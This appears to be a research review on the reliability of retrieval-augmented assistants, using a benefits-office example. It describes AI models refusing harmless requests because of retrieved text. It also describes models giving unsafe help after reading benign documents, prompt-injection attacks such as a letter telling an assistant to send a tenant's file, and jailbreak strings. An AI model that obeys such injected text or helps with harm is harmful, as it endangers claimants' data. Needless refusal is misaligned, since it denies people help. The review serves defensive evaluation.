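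If the contradiction checker made no mistakes, this procedure would keep exactly the genuine documents whenever fewer than half were hostile. For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of keeping a hostile document shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are hostile and the checker's error rates stay within limits. With m genuine documents, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two genuine answers less than 1/(2m) of the time. That limit is 6.25% for eight genuine documents and 1.25% for forty, so retrieving more documents strengthens the guarantee but makes its condition harder to meet. The checker they used was right on about 91% of a standard test and 70% of a deliberately difficult one, but those tests involve other kinds of statements, so they don't show whether it meets the condition.

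ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all of ordinary RAG's accuracy in experiments with GPT-4o-mini, ten documents and at most one prompt injection. In the table, the figures for questions are the percentage answered correctly on the Natural Questions dataset, and the figures for biographies are scores out of 100 given by another language model.

| Method | Questions: no attack | Questions: top document hostile | Questions: tenth document hostile | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: top document hostile | Biographies: tenth document hostile |
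|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

These are results against particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. RobustRAG's certified figures are lower, but they hold for any text.

More recent methods also rely on most of the documents being genuine. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measure how each document shifts the internal state of a separate model and discard the documents whose shifts lie far from the majority's. They prove that this removes every hostile document if fewer than half are hostile and the shifts from hostile and genuine documents are far enough apart. They do not claim that every false document meets the second condition. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines several samples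 of three documents each, and its default test has one hostile document among eight. Unlike RobustRAG's vote count, the guarantees of ReliabilityRAG and RAGSentinel depend on how well another model separates true documents from false ones, so an office that adopted either would have to test that model on its own letters and rules.

### Actions that documents cannot choose

Even if the office cannot guarantee a correct reply, it may be able to guarantee that no letter makes the assistant send a file to the wrong person. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that restrict agents for this purpose.

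| Design | How it works | What hostile text in documents can still change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing the model does | It can do only what developers foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any document | The content of those actions, such as the text of an email | It cannot change course because of what it reads |
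| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns only a restricted value, such as yes or no | The value for that document | The task must split into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads documents without tools | The text that the second model returns | The planner must work without seeing that text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | The values the program handles | The program must anticipate what the documents may contain |
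| Context minimization | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The reply, since this design protects against hostile requests | Details of the request are missing at the last step |

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind in which a privileged model sees only the trusted request and writes a program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from documents. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy the developers wrote checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

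At the benefits office, even the claimant's email is untrusted, so the office has to write the request itself. It asks the system to find the rules that apply, draft a reply, and send it to the address in the case file. The privileged model turns this request into a program. The quarantined model reads the claimant's email, the landlord's letter and the rules, and drafts the reply. Before the program sends the reply, the policy checks that the address came from the case file and that the recipient is allowed to read every source used in the draft. If the landlord's letter contains an instruction to send him the tenant's file, the quarantined model may copy parts of the file into the draft, but it cannot send the draft or change the address, so nothing goes to the landlord.

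The design guarantees that no document can add a tool call to the program, and that no call goes ahead if its labels break the policy. If the program branches on a value from a letter, the letter can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs. The guarantee depends on correct labels, a policy that covers every forbidden case, and an interpreter without relevant bugs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the design's restricted version of Python still has features that prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

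Given those conditions, the guarantee does not depend on what the documents contain, so it applies to October's documents as much as to March's. The model can still give a wrong answer on any date, because a forged table of rates can mislead it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that plans to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar cannot make the assistant do anything outside that plan, but it can change what the message says.

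Labels can still become wrong when text passes through the document store. If the assistant's replies go into the case file and the office treats the whole file as trusted, text that began in a landlord's letter can come back later with a trusted label. To prevent this, the office would have to store each text's original source with it and reapply that source's label whenever the assistant reads the text again.

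CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so a program may do a lot of work before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before anything runs. Their software converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a tool that examines every path through those states, to test rules such as

AG(send_email → recipient_trusted).

AG means "at every step of every path", so the rule forbids any path on which the program sends an email to an untrusted recipient. Each computed value takes the least trusted label of its inputs, so an address copied from a letter fails the rule however many steps it has passed through. If a program fails, the tool returns the offending path, and the privileged model can try to repair the program. The check must allow for a loop repeating any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs. CaMeL still checks rules that depend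 on actual values, such as a list of permitted readers, at the time of each call.

All these designs make an assistant less flexible. For example, a claimant may ask the office to send a copy of its reply to her support worker, whose address appears only in her email. The policy that stops the landlord would also block this, because both addresses come from untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant loses little in most uses, since its choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. The loss is greater in their case study of a database assistant, because the model can no longer use the results of one query to decide whether it needs another. Both are judgments from case studies rather than measurements of completed tasks.

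An organization without the means to build such a system can limit which capabilities it combines in one assistant. A letter can extract a claimant's file only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send something out. The office could let the assistant read files and letters but only save drafts, which a caseworker would send. It could also answer general questions with a separate assistant that has no access to case files. Neither arrangement prevents bad advice, and the first also depends on the caseworker's attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions and that even a vigilant reviewer may miss well-hidden data.

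### Measured resistance to prompt injection in 2026

Without such restrictions, the office must rely on the model to ignore instructions in documents, perhaps with filters around it. Models have become much better at this. The Decoder reports that attacks on a browser agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. On an independent benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

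OpenAI's figures show why testing only the chat window is not enough. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks by an automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the hostile instructions came in emails, web pages, files or tool outputs, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% for two other GPT-5.6 models. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure how likely a company using the model is to suffer a breach.

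Results also vary with the task and the number of attempts. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios must have been much more resistant than others. The office therefore cannot use the rate for one attempt to determine what a persistent attacker would achieve.

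Some published figures are for filters rather than models. VentureBeat reports that in Meta's test on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark, two Meta filters used together cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%. The office could not use such figures to rank Meta's filters against Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because the tests use different tasks and attackers. The choice of attacker alone can make a large difference. In OpenAI's test of the older GPT-5.1, an automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%.

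Willison (2026) discusses a test close to the office's situation, in which an assistant running on Opus 4.6, with written rules against obeying instructions in emails, withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. The 3/n rule would put the success rate below 0.05% only if those attempts were a random sample of all future ones, and they are not, because the next attacker may try something new. Willison accepts that training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against using these systems where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. Sending a claimant's file to a stranger would be irreversible.

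## Controlled experiments on answers: the same system with different documents

The forecast for October depends on how often new text spoils a reply, which a tester can measure by experiment but not derive from theory. The tester keeps the model, the prompt and the questions the same, changes the documents, and compares the answers. But a language model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so if a fifth of the benefits office's replies changed after an update, some of them would have changed without it.

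### Excess answer churn

In August 2026, Ning and Li published an experiment that separates the two kinds of change. They used a search index of FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, split into seven parts called shards. The system could search only the first shard, then the first three, then all seven. The model (DeepSeek V4 Flash), prompt and retriever stayed the same, and the retriever always returned eight documents. The test used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 200 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

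For each question and index size, Ning and Li saved the retrieved documents and ran the model on them twice. Both runs received identical text, so any difference between the two answers came from the model. They used another run of the model to judge which answers meant the same thing, without showing it the index size or the correct answer. They chose their main comparison, one shard against seven, before collecting any answers.

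Each question then has two answers from the small index, A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>, and two from the large one, B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub>. Let same(x, y) be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they do not. Agreement within snapshots is

w = ½ [same(A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub>) + same(B<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>2</sub>)],

and agreement between snapshots is

b = ¼ [same(A<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>1</sub>) + same(A<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>2</sub>) + same(A<sub>2</sub>, B<sub>1</sub>) + same(A<sub>2</sub>, B<sub>2</sub>)].

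Excess answer churn is the average of w − b over all questions. It measures how much more answers differ between two snapshots than between repeated runs on the same snapshot. A question contributes 1, the maximum, if both runs on the small index give one answer and both runs on the large index give another. It contributes 0 if all four runs give the same answer. If the model gives each of two answers half the time on either index, w and b are both ½ on average, so the question contributes 0 on average.

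On Natural Questions, answers from different snapshots disagreed 21.125% of the time, and answers from the same snapshot disagreed 10.875% of the time. Excess churn, the difference between these rates, was 10.25 percentage points (95% interval 7.2 to 13.4), so about half of the apparent change was ordinary variation. Subtracting this variation matters even more when a tester compares wording instead of meaning. The wording of 81.2% of answers differed between snapshots, but 74.8% also differed between repeated runs. A tester who ran each version once and compared the text would have concluded that the larger index changed about 81% of answers.

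Ning and Li show that, when answers are compared exactly, a question's expected contribution to excess churn is half the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities of its possible answers. Suppose the chance of the right answer rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance of the only wrong answer falls from 50% to 10%. The question then adds ½ (0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.16, although its failure rate has fallen by 40 points. Excess churn is therefore not the share of questions that got a new answer, and the failure rate can change by more than the excess churn.

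### How gains and losses cancel

The share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer fell by only 1.5 points on Natural Questions, even though 80 answers gained or lost a match. Ning and Li compared the first runs with each other and the second runs with each other, which gives 800 before-and-after pairs. The answer stopped matching the reference in 46 pairs and started matching it in 34, a net loss of 12.

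In another 155 pairs, the two answers had different meanings but neither matched the reference, so the change could not affect the accuracy figure. The counts for all three groups include some ordinary variation because they aren't corrected for it. The accuracy measure also required an exact match, so a full sentence containing the right answer could fail, and only about 15% of answers from the full index passed. With a more lenient grader, more of the changes would probably have affected accuracy.

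After the main analysis, Ning and Li looked for stable flips. A question was a stable flip if the two runs on each snapshot agreed with each other, but every answer from one snapshot disagreed with every answer from the other. They found 40 among the 400 Natural Questions, and these account for 10.00 of the 10.25 points of excess churn.

One of them is about the name of Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, a warship in *Star Wars*. With one shard, the system twice answered "The Devastator", which matches the reference. With seven, it twice answered "The Executor", a plausible answer but a different ship. Other flips were improvements. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, the system twice said it did not know, then twice gave the correct name, Polly Walker, after the expansion. In 35 of the 40 flips, none of the four answers matched the reference, so these flips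 did not affect the accuracy figure.

Comparing only the first and last snapshots can miss changes in between. The answers to twelve of the Natural Questions changed when the index grew from one shard to three, and changed again when it grew to seven. Six of these returned to the original answer. The benefits office could likewise see the same answer in March and October and never learn that claimants got a different one in July.

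The effect was smaller on TriviaQA, where excess churn was 2.1 points and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. When Ning and Li repeated the test on 100 of the Natural Questions with a second DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, excess churn was 8.75 points and accuracy rose by 3 points, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Answers changed in all three tests, whether average accuracy went up or down.

### Most answers survived new documents

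When the index grew, every question retrieved at least one new document, so the carry-over bound was useless here. On Natural Questions, the sets of eight documents retrieved from the two snapshots shared 1.19 documents on average, and for 28% of questions they shared none. Yet answers from the two snapshots agreed 79% of the time, compared with 89% for repeated runs.

In the earlier formula for the change in the failure rate, c·(h − g), h is 100% in the worst case. Here, if a match counts as right, h (right to wrong) was far lower, at 46/800 or 5.75%, while g (wrong to right) was 34/800 or 4.25%, and c was 100%.

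Changes in the retrieved documents did little to predict which answers would flip. Questions with stable flips kept slightly fewer of their old documents than the others, 0.8 against 1.2 on average, but the relationship was irregular and the statistical tests were inconclusive. When every question retrieves at least one new document, a tester has to generate the answers to find out which ones changed.

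These values of h and g may be too favorable for the benefits office. The prompt let the model use what it had learned in training, and exact-match accuracy was higher without documents (17.6%) than with the full index (15.1%). A model can still answer correctly from its training when the retrieved web pages are poor, but the office's assistant can only get a claimant's rent by retrieving the right email.

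### A four-step audit and its limits

Ning and Li recommend the same procedure, which they call the Snapshot Compatibility Audit, for any update that affects retrieval. The tester chooses questions without regard to how well the system answers them, and fixes the two snapshots, the prompt and the settings. The tester then collects at least two answers per question from each snapshot, and must keep answers such as "unknown", because rerunning only the disappointing ones would distort the estimate of ordinary variation. A judge who cannot tell which snapshot an answer came from compares the answers, and the tester reports agreement within snapshots, agreement between them, and the difference between the two figures. Finally, people review the stable flips and any other important changes, look at average accuracy, and decide whether to release the update.

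For the office's 500 test questions, this means 2,000 replies, two per question from each of two snapshots. Generating them is easy. It is harder to meet the other requirement, that the office kept March's documents and index, or at least ran the test twice in March.

The evidence behind the audit is narrow. Both models came from DeepSeek, and the questions were English trivia and search queries. The index always grew by the same shards in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of those particular pages. It tested only the addition of documents, not correction or deletion. The system searched once before answering. An agent that searches several times might recover from a bad result or build on it, and Ning and Li do not claim that their figure is even a lower limit for such agents. An OpenAI model agreed with 95.7% of a sample of 1,400 judgments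 about whether answers meant the same thing, but no human checked them.

Churn also doesn't measure harm. When the earnings limit rises, answers about it should change, and an audit that found no excess churn on those questions would suggest that the index is outdated. The last step therefore needs people who know the rules.

### When growth lowers accuracy

Other experiments found much larger effects of growth on accuracy. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 500 questions about the internal records of a fictional company. Their smallest document store had 1,144 documents, including all the relevant ones and a set of misleading near-matches. They kept the model and questions the same and added only background documents, in steps, until the store held 511,959 documents. The scores are out of 100 and combine correctness with completeness.

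| How the system searches | 1,144 documents | 511,959 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 74.7 | 50.5 |
| Embedding search | 58.1 | 29.9 |
| Agent that browses the files | 77.4 | 30.7 |

The agent's main problem was finding the documents. In the full store, it found at least one relevant document for only 39% of a subset of 150 questions. When Wang and colleagues gave it keyword search instead, it found one for 78%, and its score in the full store rose from 36.9 to 69.4. That was still well below the 90.1 it scored in the small store.

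The contrast with Ning and Li probably has two causes. A system can't answer questions about a fictional company from memory, so it depends on finding the right document. And all the relevant documents were there from the start, so adding more could only hurt. Growth can help when it brings in answers. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same first author as the churn experiment, found that larger collections raised average accuracy, mainly because they covered more passages containing an answer, though the gains shrank as the collections grew.

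The effect of adding documents also depends on the search method. In *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026), one agent's accuracy on 100 questions stayed at 70% to 74% as the document store grew from about 100,000 to 800,000 documents, while another agent's accuracy declined on the same stores. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), adding millions of web pages cut the accuracy of a model with embedding search from 10.4% to 7.1%. The benefits office should therefore be wary of adding thousands of documents on other subjects to its rules database, even if they are all correct.

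Wang and colleagues ran each system once per question. Random differences tend to even out over hundreds of questions, so single runs are enough to show a large fall in average accuracy, but not to identify which individual answers changed because of the documents.

### Reworded passages and missing answers

Documents can also change while the store stays the same size. In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered the passages behind 6,000 questions about company filings, economic surveys and housing programs. They reworded a passage by having a language model translate it into another language and back, or removed the words that contained the answer. They also ran tests with the passages that three embedding models retrieved.

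Their definition of robustness depends on whether the model can answer correctly without documents. If it can, it should stay correct whatever passage it gets. If it cannot, it should use the answer when the passage contains it and otherwise say that the information is missing. The nine models tested each met this standard in 36% to 51% of cases with altered documents. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3-32B scored 47%, slightly less than the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions.

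When Zeng and colleagues kept the original passage and altered only the question, the models met the standard only 55% to 65% of the time, so the study does not show that altering a document spoils half of all answers. The automatic grading, which matched text and then compared embeddings, may have rejected some good answers. The study also lacked a baseline from repeated runs, although the models ran at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. Its most useful lesson for the office is to test deletions, because a test set in which every question has an answer cannot show whether the assistant says so when a claimant's rent is no longer in the documents.

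### Old and new versions side by side

An outdated passage is more dangerous than an irrelevant one because it appears to answer the question. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the difference using successive versions of Wikipedia. Software compared each month's articles with the previous month's to find changed facts, and a language model wrote a question for each change, with its current and outdated answers. They used 10,000 of the resulting 96,124 question-answer pairs in their tests.

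In one comparison, the model received three passages, one of which always had the current answer. Either both of the others were irrelevant, or one was irrelevant and the other was outdated. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
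|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the model said it did not know. Adding more irrelevant passages reduced accuracy only slightly, and Llama 3.1 70B was still right 92.6% of the time with six of them. This fits Ning and Li's finding that most answers stayed the same even when nearly all the documents changed. Most of the new documents presumably did not contradict the right answer.

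The order of the passages also mattered. With the same three passages, Llama 3.1 70B was right 88.4% of the time when the newest came first and 73.5% when the oldest came first. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the oldest first (63.9%) than with the newest first (41.4%). Re-sorting results by date could therefore improve one model's answers and worsen another's.

Filtering by date in the retriever also had a drawback. Without it, Ouyang and colleagues found an outdated document in the top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Giving older documents less weight reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%. Their outdated documents were earlier versions of the same articles, so old and new were unusually similar, as the office's two pages on the earnings limit are.

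A system may answer incorrectly even when its retriever puts the current version first. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested stores that held several versions of the same fact, such as the teams an athlete had played for. Ordinary embedding search returned an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Murshed then compared two stores that returned the same top result for all 468 questions, so a test that checked only the first result would have rated them the same. One store had discarded the old versions, and the other had kept them, so they could appear lower in the results. When the passages carried no dates, that difference alone changed answer accuracy by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 for another.

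The models in *HoH* date from 2024, but newer ones also have trouble with conflicting records. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates workplaces where corrections arrive by chat or email while the original reports remain. With ten retrieved records, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 67.5% of simple look-up questions, 36.3% of those about conflicting sources, and 32.5% of those about earlier versions. With fifty records, the last two figures rose to 55.2% and 56.1%, so part of the problem was missing evidence.

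Adding more text can also make answers worse. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the shortest context already contained the current fact, and lengthening the context reduced the number of correct answers by 10 among the 74 questions with conflicting versions and by 3 among the 26 without. The paper attributes the decline mainly to the conflicts, but the declines were similar as a share of each group, about 14% and 12%.

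### Deleting old rules is not a solution

Keeping only current documents can cause problems, as Liu, Cao and Li (2026) show in *RAG or Learning?*. They built a store of dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025 and tested three models whose training data ended before then. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 14.8% to 86.7% on questions about a single recent date. Accuracy with retrieval was only 50.5% when an answer needed facts from several dates, and 25.4% when it also needed several sources.

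On questions about events before 2024, retrieval cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.3% to 9.9%. One such question asks who was the richest person in the world in March 2014. GPT-4o may well be able to answer "Bill Gates" without retrieval, but the store lists only people who held the position from 2024 onward. Liu and colleagues raised accuracy on the older questions to 64.0% with a system that has the model recall earlier events and puts them on a timeline with the retrieved facts. Without the recall step, accuracy was 6.3%. The benefits office should not rely on a model's memory of last year's payment rates, so it will have to keep its old pages in the store along with the new ones.

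The old page's wording about its own status may then make a large difference. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. They selected questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then gave it one genuine but outdated document. In medicine, a small Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers and a small Qwen model lost 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, they lost 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

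None of the correct medical answers from six open models became wrong when the models received the matching up-to-date documents, so the errors came from the content of the outdated documents. The rates for outdated documents are much higher than the 5.75% in Ning and Li's experiment. An office that estimates h from routine growth would therefore badly underestimate the effect of losing a current page and keeping the old one.

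Ahmed and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models, whereas the largest model in *HoH* performed best. This may be because *HoH* always supplied the current passage as well, so a better model could choose it.

They then took 50 of the changes and asked each question twice with the same old document, once with a date when the guidance still applied and once with a later date. Dates alone had little effect. Two models of about 70 billion parameters switched to the new answer in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, they switched in 47 to 50. The models only had to choose between two answers, which is easier than writing a letter, but the result suggests that "applies until March 31" on the old page would help more than its publication date. The end date has to be right. When Ahmed and colleagues gave incorrect dates to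 a retriever that favored recent documents, it never selected the current one.

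## Controlled experiments on safety: harmless documents and changed refusals

A safety test checks whether a system refuses requests it should refuse, such as requests for help with a crime. Suppose the benefits office buys a language model that refused nearly every harmful request in its developer's tests. The office also screens its rules database and finds nothing dangerous. But the database includes guidance for staff on how investigators detect benefit fraud. If someone asks the assistant for help cheating the office, the retriever will probably find that guidance and add it to the model's prompt.

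The developer never tested that prompt. Adding retrieval changes the text of every prompt, so c in the carry-over bound is 100%, and the developer's result guarantees nothing about the assistant.

### Two checks that do not add up

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered each question once without documents and once with the five English Wikipedia paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest. These paragraphs contained no planted hostile instructions. The classifier Llama Guard 2 judged whether each reply was safe. Most of the models gave far more unsafe replies with documents. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the unsafe replies spread from 7 of 16 risk categories to all 16.

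Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so An and colleagues had two models judge the documents as well. They counted a document as unsafe only if both models flagged it, and found at least one such document for 5.3% of questions. The table shows how often five of the eleven models gave an unsafe reply.

| Model | No documents | All documents judged safe | At least one judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
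| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Only 5.3% of the questions came with an unsafe document, so if harmless documents had no effect, the rate with documents could not have exceeded 5.6%. In fact, 82% of the unsafe replies came with documents that the judges had judged safe. Checking the model and the documents separately therefore did not give an upper limit on the rate of unsafe replies when the two were combined.

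The judges may have missed some harmful text, since a document passed if either of them cleared it. But for missed text to explain the whole increase, the judges would have had to miss it for about a quarter of the questions whose documents they passed, assuming missed documents do as much damage as flagged ones. That seems unlikely, because An and colleagues also read a sample of the documents and were satisfied with the judges' work.

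Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with the same documents. Without documents it had the same score as Llama-3-8B, so a buyer who compared the two models only on that test would have seen no difference. Gemma-7B's rate fell because it was poor at using documents in general. It also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

An and colleagues read some of the unsafe replies that the other models gave after safe documents. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about how the police track vehicles into advice on escaping them. In others, the model added harmful details that were not in the documents, although it was instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, does not carry over well to summarizing sources. Their experiment cannot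 confirm this, because the prompts with documents also had different instructions.

An and colleagues also used software to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions when it had no documents. Most of these strings stopped working once the system retrieved documents. Strings optimized with documents in the prompt worked better, but adding a string to the question changed which documents the retriever found, which weakened the attack. After an update to the documents, a known attack may therefore fail and a failed one may start to work, so a record of past attacks also applies only to the snapshot on which they were tested.

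### Agents that decide when to search

In that experiment, the model received documents whether it needed them or not. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) instead let the model decide whether to search. They compared five models, four small open ones and GPT-4o-mini, with and without agent software that could search Wikipedia or the web. Without this software, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% of the requests in one set of harmful tasks. It refused 68% with Wikipedia search, and 57% or 63% with web search, depending on the software.

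The models also became more biased. On questions that invite stereotyped answers, Gemma3-4B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 52% when it could search Wikipedia, and its average score for avoiding stereotypes fell from 4.83 to 2.22 out of 5. With web access its scores were 2.88 and 2.44, so wider access did not always do more damage. Adding ethical reminders to the agent's instructions usually restored some of the lost refusals, but seldom all of them.

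Yu and colleagues claim that the loss of safety is "largely independent" of the retrieved text. Their evidence comes from one model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters. Most of the loss of safety appeared as soon as the model could retrieve a single document. Letting it search four times, with ten documents each time, made little further difference. A better search method also made little difference, though it found about 50% of the relevant documents on a separate test, compared with 17% for the weaker method.

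Yu and colleagues varied only the number of documents and the quality of the search. The agent always searched for material on the subject of the request, and they never gave it documents about something else, so the experiment did not test whether the claim holds in general. If it did hold, a safety test with retrieval switched on would remain valid for any later snapshot, because the content of the documents would hardly matter.

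### Related documents and documents that hold the answer

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, September 2026) made that comparison on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used 346 harmful questions, each based on a Wikipedia article that contains the answer. Every model received every question under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the article, documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and random harmless documents. The researchers chose the documents themselves, so a model could not look safe because a poor retriever had missed the article. A majority vote of three safety classifiers determined whether each reply was safe.

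All five models gave unsafe replies most often when a document contained the answer and least often with random documents. With related documents, Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more unsafe replies than it did without documents and Phi-4-14B gave slightly more, while the other three gave about as many or fewer.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how often a reply gave the correct answer to the harmful question.

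| Model | No documents | Answer in a document | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The classifiers judged fewer replies unsafe than these figures might suggest, partly because some correct answers were descriptions of historical events.

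These results contradict Yu and colleagues' general claim. Ministral gave the harmful answer 0.9% of the time with one set of documents and 90.7% of the time with another, so the documents' content mattered a great deal. Random documents made every model safer, so the results also rule out the idea that any long text in the prompt weakens a model's safety training.

The finding that safe documents can make a safe model unsafe still holds, but only for some models. It may also partly reflect what An and colleagues counted as safe. Their judges could have rated an ordinary encyclopedia article as safe even if it answered a harmful question. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, every document that contained an answer was an ordinary Wikipedia article, and few organizations would think to remove those from a document store.

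Even a page that argues against a harmful act can make a model more likely to help with it. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests, with or without a real web page, and had GPT-4o score the replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full help). The average score was 1.80 with no page, 1.72 with a page on an unrelated subject, 2.25 with a page that warned against the act, and 2.91 with a page that would help someone do it. The warning pages often lacked the harmful details that appeared in the replies, so the models must have supplied those details themselves, which supports one of An and colleagues' explanations.

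Three of these models also appear in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, and the two studies broadly agree about them. A warning page raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B's only from 1.76 to 1.93 and left Gemma-3-12B's almost unchanged (2.02 and 1.97). The vulnerability seems to be a stable, measurable property of a model.

### Refusals that depend on missing information

Random documents made the models safer partly because the models often replied that the documents did not contain the requested information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted such replies separately from refusals on safety grounds, which may persist when the documents change. A model that declines for lack of information may answer as soon as someone adds a document that has it.

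Suppose the benefits office tests its assistant in March with questions about committing fraud. The assistant replies each time that it has no information on the subject, and the office scores these replies as safe. In June the office adds the investigators' manual, and the same questions now retrieve pages that describe how people have cheated the system. The office can't tell from the March score how the assistant will respond once it has those pages. It could have learned more by sorting the March refusals by the reasons given.

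Documents can also cause the opposite error. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes systems that refuse harmless requests because some of the retrieved text is harmful. For example, a claimant might ask for help after her landlord threatens her, and the assistant might refuse because it has retrieved the threatening letter.

For this reason, a high refusal rate is not enough to show that a system is safe. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with prompts about biological research, found that Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the comparison but barely distinguished between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. A model can also respond to a harmful request without giving harmful help. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 refused only 19% of hazardous science questions, yet its answers were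 the least harmful of any standard model's. The office should test harmful and harmless requests together, and grade what the assistant says as well as whether it refuses.

### Why screening the documents is not enough

A stricter filter on the office's documents may not solve the problem. When Nawal and colleagues ran their web pages through the classifier Llama Guard 3, it flagged only 39% of the pages that would directly help with a harmful act. It also flagged 19% of the warning pages, which a filter should keep.

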